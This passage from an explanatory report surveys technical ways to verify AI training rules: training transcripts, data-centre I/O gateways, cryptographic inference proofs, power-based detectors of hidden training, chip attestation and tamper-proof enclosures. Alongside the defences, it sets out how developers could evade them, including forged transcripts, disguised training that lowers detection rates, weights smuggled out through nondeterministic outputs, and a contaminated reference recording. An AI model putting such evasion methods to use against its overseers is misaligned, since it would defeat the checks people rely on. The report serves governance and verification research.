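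### How a developer could fake a transcript

Proof-of-learning was designed to catch outsiders who stole a finished model and claimed to have trained it. A developer trying to deceive an inspector is better equipped than those outsiders, because it has the real training transcript and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on a forgery that let it break the rules. Researchers had already fooled the original version of proof-of-learning when Shavit wrote, and he left finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

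A developer could try to hide earlier training by claiming that the weights in a snapshot were the random numbers the run started from, or by reporting one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. These tricks are easy to block. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known formula generates from a short seed, so that the inspector can regenerate them. A strict version of this rule would also forbid fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model, so developers who want to fine-tune would presumably have to hand over the earlier model's transcript too.

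A developer could also commit to its settings and data before the run by having the chips log a hash of them. The developer doesn't yet know when the snapshots will be taken or what the weights will be, so it can't prepare a false transcript that leads to those weights. This works when the training data is a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data during the run, and Shavit had no obvious way to extend the method to that case. This is a serious gap for rules about AI agents, because developers rely on reinforcement learning to train agents.

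The inspector does have one advantage, since the developer must hand over its transcript without knowing which tests the inspector will run. Nuclear inspectors keep some of their methods secret for the same reason. But secret tests suit a national regulator better than a treaty, where each side will want to know how the other might accuse it of cheating.

### Checking a model without seeing it

Developers don't want to give a government their weights, data and code, especially a foreign one. Shavit proposes a small cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of its transcript, and the inspector uses them to choose which segments and data samples to check. The developer then loads the files into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes.

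Next, the cluster repeats the chosen segments. For a segment that ends at a chip's snapshot, it compares the recomputed weights with the copy that the chip saved. It can't compare hashes instead, because rounding differences would change the hash completely. If the transcript passes, the cluster can also run the regulator's other checks, such as searching the sampled data or testing the finished model for dangerous abilities. The inspector learns whether the developer passed without the secrets leaving the cluster.

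The inspector has to trust the machine's results, and the developer has to be confident that it won't leak confidential information. The machine also needs chips similar to the ones the developer used, so Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of chip. A domestic regulator could probably buy the equipment and have the developer's engineers examine it. This would be much harder between the United States and China, since each would suspect that the other had tampered with the chips.

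### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to collect the evidence without chips that both sides trust. They would leave the AI chips unchanged and put a gateway on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. The gateway would hash everything that passes through and send the inspector only the hashes, while the developer would have to store the data. Later, the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where machines would repeat the declared work to check whether it produces the same output.

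Each side monitors the other's part of the gateway through optical splitters, glass components that copy the light in one fibre into a second. The developer can use its copy to check that the inspector gets only hashes. Some fields in network messages have to contain random numbers, and whoever chose those numbers could use them to smuggle out information. So each side commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can encode information in the gaps between them.

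Inspectors can again check a random sample instead of every record. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer whose 100,000-GPU data centre serves customers at full capacity would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million. This is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre, even though they deliberately assumed wasteful storage. At the same price per disk, the 1,000 petabytes of checkpoints in the earlier example would cost about €18 million to store.

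These figures are estimates, and nobody has yet built the whole gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that faster devices already do each part of the job, for instance in financial markets.

The gateway can't prevent one kind of leak. Repeated inference has the same rounding problem as repeated training, so the facility has to tolerate small differences in a model's answers, and a developer can hide a message in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the total is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is their worst case, in which the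 developer controls every answer and the chips run constantly. Exact repetition would remove most of the leak. It is already possible when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are all the same, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes it easier.

The gateway is designed for data centres that answer customers' requests. It makes a secretly trained model hard to get out of the building, but doesn't directly stop the training run. A developer that wants to use the model inside the building, for example to do AI research, might need to send out very little data. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to other checks, including recorders on the cables between the chips, which they plan to describe separately. They also assume that guards or sensors would detect any secret radio transmitter or extra cable.

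### A system for chips already in use

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, combines network recorders and recomputation into a full system for verifying an agreement between rival states. Its main attraction is that it should take only weeks or months to install, because it should work with existing AI hardware and ordinary components, whereas Shavit's design needs chips with the right security features.

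An inspector can keep a record of the whole training run and check only a small part of it. Simple recorders, whose circuits nobody can reprogram, send the inspector hashes of the network traffic. The developer lists which piece of work each hash belongs to. When the inspector challenges an entry, the developer takes the data to a sealed room, where several machines from different suppliers repeat the computation independently. Each side relies on machines it has built itself, so a hidden flaw in one machine should make its results differ from the others'.

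*A System Overview* assumes that inspectors face a government and all its companies working together, with the best hackers in the world, which is a tougher opponent than a regulator would normally face. It calls for recorders that capture enough to identify every pass of data through a model, rather than just the total FLOP of a run or how a data centre divides its time between training and inference. Inspectors could then detect even an approved model doing forbidden work. A regulator that only wants to know whether a company in its own country has passed 10^25 FLOP would need far less information.

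Because this approach doesn't rely on the chips being trustworthy, the inspecting side would need people to guard the building and continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, how the recorders are wired, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. According to the paper, governments and companies would probably accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets, and nobody has measured the real cost.

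When a hash fails to match, the cause might be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Inspectors need to find out which, because the checks won't deter anyone if cheats can always blame a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if every malfunction counts as a violation. *A System Overview* proposes extensive testing to learn what ordinary errors look like, and an agreed series of investigations that ends by identifying the cause. It doesn't yet specify the steps, and it describes its own account of the threats as under-developed.

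Recomputation is far from standard in plans for AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published proposals and finds that seven would send inspectors on site, but only three would rerun declared work. Four include cryptographic proof of training, which would in principle make the trusted cluster unnecessary.

### Proof by cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that certain weights came from training on certain data and settings, and the inspector could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights, data or settings. Shavit ruled this out in 2023 because the techniques didn't scale to long sequences of updates to billions of weights.

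These proofs have since become much faster, at least for inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that proves that a particular reply came from a particular model. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash. FlashProve then proves that the committed weights generated each reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

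*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports measurements for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. One H100 can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check.

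Proving a reply with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the system can't handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which is short for a chatbot and too short for most agents, whose tasks can run to many thousands of tokens. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's team formally proved the protocol sound but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the proved version and the working code all match.

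A regulator could use FlashProve to check that customers are getting the model that passed the required tests, without a trusted machine to compare the hashes. The developer could prove just one in 10,000 replies, chosen at random, which would add less than 1% to its computing costs even at the higher figure.

Training is much harder to prove. FlashProve proves what a fixed set of weights produced, but a proof of training would also have to cover how the errors changed the weights through a very long series of updates. Even if someone built such a system with the same 72-fold overhead, proving a whole run would be impractical. A site with the computing power of 760,000 H100s could train a model the size of Grok 4 in 19 days, but would then need almost four years to prove that it had done so.

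Random sampling would reduce the compute needed for proofs, as it does for recomputation. Proving 300 segments out of 100,000 would take about 22% of the run's original compute, compared with 0.3% for repeating the same segments in a trusted cluster. If the run were divided into only 10,000 segments, proving 300 of them would take more than twice as much compute as the training. A developer might still accept the 22% overhead to avoid putting its weights into a machine that a rival government helped to build. A company dealing with its own country's regulator would obviously choose the trusted cluster.

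## Can monitors detect training that a developer has not declared?

Recomputation and cryptographic proofs test what a developer has said about a training run. A developer that wants to break the rules might train a model without declaring it, using chips it has declared for another purpose, such as answering customers' queries. Shavit's snapshots could expose this, but the chips already in data centres don't take them, and Shavit would exempt chips used for work other than AI. A regulator would therefore want a monitor that can detect from outward signs, such as power use, whether a chip is training a model.

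Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, separates detecting undeclared training from finding unreported data centres. When looking for undeclared training, the inspector already knows where the chips are and is checking whether they are doing the declared work.

### What training looks like from outside

Each training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the chip runs examples through the network. In the backward pass, it calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Updating the weights takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to read and rewrite them, so it spends most of that time waiting for its memory and draws less power.

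Training adds backward passes to the forward passes used in inference, so it takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text. Its power use also dips briefly at each update, which does not happen during inference.

Training on a large cluster gives another sign, because the chips all compute at the same time and then all slow down to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle based on published measurements. In the model, the cycle repeats about once a second, and power falls by about 30% during each exchange. If the chips draw 100 megawatts while computing, the load drops by about 30 megawatts each time. Power use during inference is much less regular, because requests arrive at random times and the chips process them in groups that keep changing.

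### Using the chip's own readings

Researchers identified computer workloads from such side effects well before anyone tried to enforce AI rules this way. In 2019, Gangwal and colleagues used a processor's internal counters to find hidden cryptocurrency mining (cited in Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable reveals the structure of the neural network it is running. In 2023, Patel and colleagues found that training and inference had different power patterns in Microsoft's cloud data centres. A regulator has a harder problem than most of these researchers did, because a developer may try to disguise training as another workload.

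Rahman and Tajdari tested whether readings that NVIDIA GPUs already produce are enough to detect training. They recorded nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Collecting these readings doesn't noticeably slow the chip, and they don't include the model's weights or training data. A more detailed profiling tool used in earlier work made programs take at least 13 times as long to run.

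The experiment covered nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. It included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as video rendering and physics simulations. Rahman and Tajdari used these runs to build a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to the readings.

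The random forest was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari left one type of GPU out of the examples it learned from and then tested it on that type, it was right at least 99.4% of the time on undisguised work. Accuracy on unfamiliar hardware is useful to a regulator because manufacturers release new chips every year or two.

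They also disguised some of the training, and improved the detector after each of five rounds. In the hardest round, the person hiding the training could study how the detector worked, and detection fell as low as 6%. After retraining, the detector caught all the training under disguises it had been trained on, but only 43% to 87% under the hardest disguises it hadn't. A regulator can retrain a detector only on disguises the regulator knows about, so the 43% to 87% range is the better guide to how well a detector might work against a new disguise.

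Training on several GPUs was harder to hide, partly because the chips have to exchange so much data. The improved detector caught at least 99.6% of this training, even when it was disguised in unfamiliar ways. The largest machines tested had eight GPUs.

The bigger weakness is that software reports the readings. A developer who controls the machine could send invented readings, or replay readings recorded during permitted work, while the chip trains a model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the hardware protects and signs the readings and checks that nobody has replaced the monitoring program, but today's chips don't do all of this.

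The problem is smaller for developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because the cloud company runs the underlying system and can collect the readings itself. This wouldn't help with a company that owns its data centres, unless the regulator trusts that company's readings.

### Clamping a sensor to the power cable

An inspector can measure a chip's electric current directly instead of trusting the software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. The probe senses the magnetic field that the current produces. The developer can change the current by changing the chip's work, but can't simply make the probe report a false value.

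Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 ordinary traces, each five seconds long. They trained 17 publicly available language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, in three ways each and also ran inference on them. They also recorded 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. A random forest sorted traces from models left out of its training data into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy.

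The probe took 10 million measurements a second, but the forest did almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one measurement in 256. Cheaper sensors would therefore probably be good enough. The weight update was particularly easy to recognise.

The detector again performed worse when the researchers deliberately concealed the training. In the hardest of four tests, the original detector caught 30% to 74% of it. Adding examples of the other kinds of concealment raised this to between 48% and 88%, and a separate check for the dip at each weight update raised it to at least 98%.

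Concealment also slowed training by 28% to 69%. With the same slowdown, the 19-day run in the earlier example would take 26 to 61 days. A developer that badly wanted an undeclared model might still accept the delay and expense, but the longer run would give inspectors more time to find it.

Built-in readings are cheap and describe nine aspects of the chip's work, but the regulator has to trust the machine that reports them. A probe measures only one thing but is harder to fool. Someone has to install it and make sure nobody tampers with it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would probably require inspectors to monitor the site continuously.

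Monitoring every chip at one of the largest sites would take hundreds of thousands of probes. Random sampling helps less with probes than with Shavit's snapshots, because a developer who can see which chips have probes will train on the others. The inspector would have to hide the probes, move them unpredictably, or measure many chips through one meter.

### Flagging anything that is not declared work

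Both of these detectors learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on examples of permitted work, so that anything sufficiently different sets off an alarm. The regulator doesn't have to predict how a developer might disguise training. To avoid an alarm, the developer has to make training closely resemble the permitted work, which is harder than making it not look like training.

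Earlier researchers identified supercomputer jobs from their power signatures, but assumed that nobody was hiding anything. Kimpson found no previous experiment that used this approach with an external sensor to find concealed AI training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current draw from one H200 chip running a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. The monitor was an isolation forest, a program that repeatedly splits data at random and gives high scores to items that are quickly separated from the rest, which tend to be unusual.

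The monitor scored five seconds of current at a time, moving forward one second between scores. It raised an alarm when three out of five successive scores were above a threshold that Kimpson had set using separate recordings of permitted work.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The recording cut off four of them, and the monitor detected the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began, perhaps because the previous episode had only just ended. For the remaining 141, the median delay before detection was 3.0 seconds.

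A conventional detector that had seen examples of both training and permitted work on the same GPU also caught all 188 episodes. The difference was clearer when Kimpson tried detectors built from other recordings, one of which caught only 0.6% of the recordings of the concealed run that was hardest to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp's original detector missed that run entirely. Their improved version caught it but also mistook every recording of permitted prompt-reading for training.

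Differences between the two sets of equipment may explain some of this. Even so, a regulator who builds a detector in a laboratory can't assume it will work at a real site, and should test it there on both permitted work and known training.

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. When the GPU ran undeclared calculations other than training, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. An alarm is still worth investigating if the developer has promised to use the chip only to answer customers' requests.

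### Why the reference recording has to be honest

The inspector has to record the permitted work on the developer's own chips, which gives the developer a chance to interfere. If the developer trains a model during the recording, the monitor will classify training as normal. It can then fail to raise an alarm during hidden training later, so the inspector sees the same results as at an honest company.

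An innocent omission is usually easier to notice. When Kimpson left idling and prompt-reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. That monitor would be unusable, but the inspector would know something was wrong. It was more dangerous to use idling to set the alarm threshold without first training the monitor to treat idling as normal. The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it also raised no alarms during permitted work.

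An inspector can catch that mistake by running some known training and checking that the alarm goes off. This test does not rule out sabotage. In one of Kimpson's experiments with a contaminated reference, the monitor still detected ordinary training but missed concealed training. The test training therefore has to resemble the declared work about as closely as hidden training might.

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recording and spread it over several days. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of one inference run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The inspector would also have to record each new kind of work the developer declares, and Kimpson didn't test how much effort this would take for a company with many models.

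This approach should work best for chips that run a narrow, stable set of workloads. Shavit's exempt chips are a good example, since the operator of a cluster that only runs climate simulations has little reason to run anything else. A research cluster is much harder to cover because its users are expected to keep trying new things.

### The false-alarm problem

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which sounds manageable. But suppose that a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each with its own monitor, and that the same rate applies independently to each of them:

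10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms per hour

This comes to about 27,000 alarms a day at a company that has done nothing wrong. If each one takes an inspector ten minutes, about 190 inspectors would have to be on duty around the clock. Shavit's worldwide scheme would need only about 23 to catch runs of 10^26 FLOP.

The actual rate of false alarms could be much higher or lower. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only alarm came during that time. The monitor raised no alarms when Kimpson tested it on declared inference, but that test lasted less than half an hour. With so little data, the 95% upper limit is 6.3 false alarms an hour, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 GPUs. A data centre that serves customers is rarely idle, so a regulator most needs a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate during inference.

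Detectors that look for training also raise false alarms. At Rahman and Tajdari's 3% error rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 300 out of 10,000 GPUs that were not training models each time it checked them all. A regulator could reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but would then miss more real training.

Kimpson's alarm already requires three high scores out of five, but this prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect. About 0.1% of scores were wrong while the GPU was idle. If errors were independent, three out of five would be wrong only once every few years, yet Kimpson got a false alarm in 8.35 hours. One alarm is weak evidence that errors cluster, but they probably do, because successive scores share four of their five seconds of data and one unusual moment can make several scores wrong.

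A regulator can wait much longer for confirmation, because a large training run takes days or weeks. For example, it could ignore a GPU unless the GPU triggered three separate alarms within an hour, or one alarm that didn't stop. If each GPU triggers a false alarm every 8.8 hours on average, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, but only about 2 of those GPUs would reach three in that hour. This assumes that each alarm is independent of the one before.

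Comparing chips should help too, since a serious training run uses many of them at once. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, about 3 of the 10,000 GPUs will be in alarm at any moment. By chance alone, that number would reach 20 only about once a century. A hidden run on 1,000 GPUs would probably set off hundreds of alarms together, so flagging any moment with 20 or more alarms would easily catch it.

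False alarms can also happen together. A harmless software update could change the power use of every GPU in the building and set off all 10,000 monitors. Nobody knows how often this would happen, so the once-a-century figure only shows how much pooling could help under ideal conditions.

### One meter for the whole building

Kimpson, Baker and Graham take pooling further by replacing the individual probes with a single meter on the building's power supply. Their detector looks for the regular rhythm of a large training run and can follow that rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations where the developer made no effort to hide, it caught at least 96% of training in five-minute recordings, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed only two measurements a second.

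A 1% rate would still produce about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence. For each recording, they calculate p, roughly the fraction of innocent recordings that look at least as suspicious, and convert it into a factor:

e = 1 / (2√p)

They multiply these factors as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical innocent recording has a p of 0.5 and a factor of about 0.7, which lowers the product. A recording that looks more suspicious than all 5,000 innocent examples has a factor of about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise the alarm.

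When a site has no hidden run, the factor averages at most 1. If the recordings are independent, the chance that such a site ever reaches 1,000 is therefore at most 0.1%, however long the inspector watches. The method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, which is consistent with that limit.

Combining recordings also made concealment less effective. The best concealment method that Kimpson and colleagues tried hid the training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 75% of the training runs that used it within six hours and 87% within a day. The method also required 93% more compute to reach the same result, at least for a small model with 30 million weights.

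Monitors and regulators would have to act quickly at the largest sites. The 760,000-chip site in the earlier example could pass 10^25 FLOP in about 9 hours, or almost 18 hours if concealment required 93% more compute. Most of the simulated runs would have set off an alarm by then, but the regulator would still need time to investigate and order the developer to stop. That would be much easier during a 19-day run.

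All of these results come from simulated power data. In a real data centre, some power-control hardware also has a regular rhythm, and so does some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents in equal portions. Data centres may also install equipment to smooth their power demand and help the electricity grid, which could weaken the signal at the meter. The inspector might then have to measure closer to the chips.

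### What happens after an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules. The developer may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration.

Most of these investigations would have to be automatic. If a second sensor with independent errors cleared 99% of the false alarms, the 1,100 an hour in the example would fall to 11. An inspector could then ask the developer to explain the remaining cases, and could rerun some of the declared work to check it. Inspectors would visit only if a case was still unexplained.

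The regulator should probably also keep secret exactly which alarms it ignores. If it published a rule dismissing anything shorter than an hour, a developer would know how long it could train without attracting attention.

### When some training is allowed

These monitors are most useful at sites whose operators have promised not to train models at all. Leading developers train constantly, and most of their runs may be small or properly declared, so a regulator learns nothing new by detecting training at their sites. The regulator needs to know whether there is an undeclared run, and whether that run is large enough to break a rule.

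Monitors can't detect undeclared training from total energy use alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an A100, an older GPU, used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the precision of the numbers. A developer could therefore use the expected amount of energy and still do more computation than it had declared.

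In the worst case studied, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at the declared precision. This is a cautious upper limit, and it can exceed 100% because chips work faster at lower precision. One schedule constructed for the study hid at least 41%. Under much stricter conditions, in which the inspector could also repeat the declared work, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. Power monitoring is therefore much better at supporting other checks than at measuring a developer's total compute.

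For a developer with 1.7 million H100s, even 5.9% is equivalent to about 100,000 chips, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in less than five months. A regulator would need to combine power readings with other evidence, such as records of the traffic between chips.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of any of these monitors on a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, and the two experiments with external probes used one. All three used NVIDIA hardware, so they don't show whether the methods would work on Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips.

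Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many GPUs with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment. Companies that run large clusters keep their detailed power data private. Before installing any new sensors, a regulator could require a few of these companies to share power recordings of known training and inference. This would show how often the detectors raise false alarms in a real data centre, which tests on a single GPU can't show.

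## Can the chips themselves prove compliance or refuse to break a rule?

External monitors can show that a chip is probably training a model, but they can't identify the model or stop the training. Hardware inside the chip, or sealed in next to it, could in principle do both. Some of this hardware is already sold, because companies that run their models on other people's chips want proof that nobody can copy the weights. The rest, including processors that count FLOP and circuits that stop a chip when its permission expires, exists mainly as designs.

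### How attestation works

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its own identity, software or work. The signature depends on a pair of numbers called keys. The chip signs with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this chip signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

On NVIDIA's recent GPUs, the process has four steps:

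1. The factory fixes a private key in the silicon. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host computer never have access to it.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, and runs nothing that fails the check. Ansari lists this among the features of the H100.
3. The GPU signs a report on its hardware and settings. The server's main processor adds a report on the software it has loaded.
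4. An outside service compares both reports with a list of approved values. If they match, the owner of the model sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The model then runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that these environments first protected work on ordinary processors and that NVIDIA extended them to GPUs as AI work moved there.

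NVIDIA designed this to protect a developer from the owner of the data centre, but a regulator has to worry about the developer, who chooses the software. The signed report proves which program started, but somebody has to judge whether that program is acceptable. A regulator could examine a training program in advance, approve a version that logs the data and compute it uses, and use the chips' reports to confirm that the developer ran that version.

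Some companies are working on records of this kind. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes EQTY Lab's approach, in which the hardware's keys sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs any data or code loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

The developer can also train a model with the protected mode switched off, which leaves no record to check. Attestation therefore helps most when the developer must account for every chip, so that a chip without a signed record counts as unexplained.

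### How many chips can one report cover?

Frontier training runs on many thousands of GPUs. In April 2026, Ansari, citing a 2025 statement, wrote that trusted execution environments on GPUs did not yet support work across multiple GPUs. NVIDIA's documentation shows this is out of date.

| Hardware | Largest protected group | Protection of the links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 8 GPUs | Not encrypted in the 8-GPU mode |
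| B200 and B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Inside the protected area |

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the 8-GPU mode for the two older chips separately from their ordinary single-GPU mode. In the 8-GPU mode, NVIDIA left the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, although the signed report covers the four switches that connect them. The newest system puts a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one protected area.

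A frontier cluster with 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 of these racks, and a regulator would have to combine their reports into one account of the training run. A talk at CC Summit (2026), a conference on this technology, described the challenge of attesting even one rack, with its dozens of GPUs, processors and switches, as a single trusted system.

The protection slows inference only slightly. NVIDIA measured a loss of speed of 1% to 7.5%, depending on the length and number of requests, on B300 chips running a model with 397 billion weights. It gives no figures for training, where the chips exchange far more data. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1% to 2%, and perhaps 5% if a regulation required it.

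Physical attacks are a bigger concern. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA did not claim that its protection could withstand sophisticated tampering, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in similar protection on ordinary processors. Petrie and Aarne think the protection may be good enough for a regulator dealing with companies in its own country, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break into its own chips. A rival government could hide such an effort much more easily.

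### A second processor that observes the first

Aarne and Petrie's safety rules would rely on a guarantee processor sealed in with the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) places this processor between the AI chip and everything else. The processor can read all data and instructions going in or out and some of the chip's internal state, and it encrypts what leaves so that only approved recipients can read it.

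With this arrangement, inspectors don't have to understand the AI chip, whose design is a trade secret. The guarantee processor can be much simpler, and its designers can publish the plans. It can also check the AI chip by repeating a random part of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU (the generation that includes the B200), which is about 0.5% of the GPU's capacity. This is Shavit's recomputation idea, except that the check happens on the spot and the data stays inside the enclosure.

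Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting only its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%.

For each piece of work, the guarantee processor signs a receipt that records the input data, what the chip did with it and the output. Other guarantee processors can combine these receipts into a more general one, such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train", which is all the regulator sees. But if a program can't check that statement, a person has to read the detailed receipts, and the developer loses much of its privacy.

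Receipts could also show that a developer has not hidden a training run. To do this, the receipts for every declared job, together with idle time, would have to account for all the computing the data centre could have done. This would fix a weakness in Brundage and colleagues' simple comparison when it is applied to a company like OpenAI, which uses much of its computing power for experiments. The company could prove, without describing its experiments, that none of them were part of an undeclared training run.

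The same hardware could run a safety test while hiding the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. Hiding the questions would make it harder to train a model specifically to pass the test. Researchers have built a prototype using existing trusted execution environments.

### Counting FLOP without counting twice

Adding up the compute behind a model is hard because chips constantly pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice.

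Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor list every contributing chip separately. The processor sends its list with the data, and the recipient keeps the higher of the two figures for each chip. In the example, both lists would end up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

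A developer could try to cheat by stopping a run just below the legal limit, saving the weights, and loading them into a "new" run as if they were ordinary data. To prevent this, the chips would accept a large file from outside only after an auditor confirmed where it came from or a long waiting period passed. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a wait of three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten stages and more than two years of waiting in total. Small amounts of data could enter freely, but the guarantee processor would log them so that they couldn't add up to a large amount.

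The method depends on an accurate count from each chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this from the chip's built-in counters, its program code or its power use. Power use would be a poor choice because the energy a chip uses per operation varies so much.

A developer could also train several models, each below the limit, and send each question to the model that answers it best. The guarantee processors could not easily detect that the models belonged to one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single large model, and suggest that developers report basic facts about their training runs so that a regulator could look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

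### What the enclosure does

The owner of a chip can take it apart, so the AI chip and guarantee processor would sit in a sealed enclosure. How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what the regulator wants it to do.

If the regulator only wants honest records of past work, the enclosure can be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace. Seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use might be enough. An attacker might get past a few seals undetected, but doing so on thousands of chips would be much harder.

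If the chip also has to enforce a rule in future, the enclosure must do more than show signs of tampering, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could remove the guarantee processor and carry on training. Sensors in the enclosure's walls would detect a break-in and erase the private key, so the chip could no longer sign anything. The enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

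An enclosure that disables a chip when someone tampers with it is difficult to build. A B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for tools. The sensors need a battery in case somebody cuts the power. False alarms could also be expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 went off by mistake each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 chips a year, worth $1 million to $4 million in total at 2023 prices.

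Companies have sold sealed processors for banking and encryption for decades, and nobody has publicly broken the best current ones. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat them, and say the cost per chip is hard to estimate. That cost matters because a state that needs a month of laboratory work per chip can't unlock 50,000 chips for a secret training run. Ansari makes a similar argument, but thinks the greater danger is that a state might plant a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip.

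### Operating licences

An operating licence is a cryptographic permission that lets a chip run at full speed for a limited time. The regulator renews it as long as the developer follows the rules. If it expires, the chip slows down or stops. A simple "stop" signal wouldn't work, because the chip's owner could block it.

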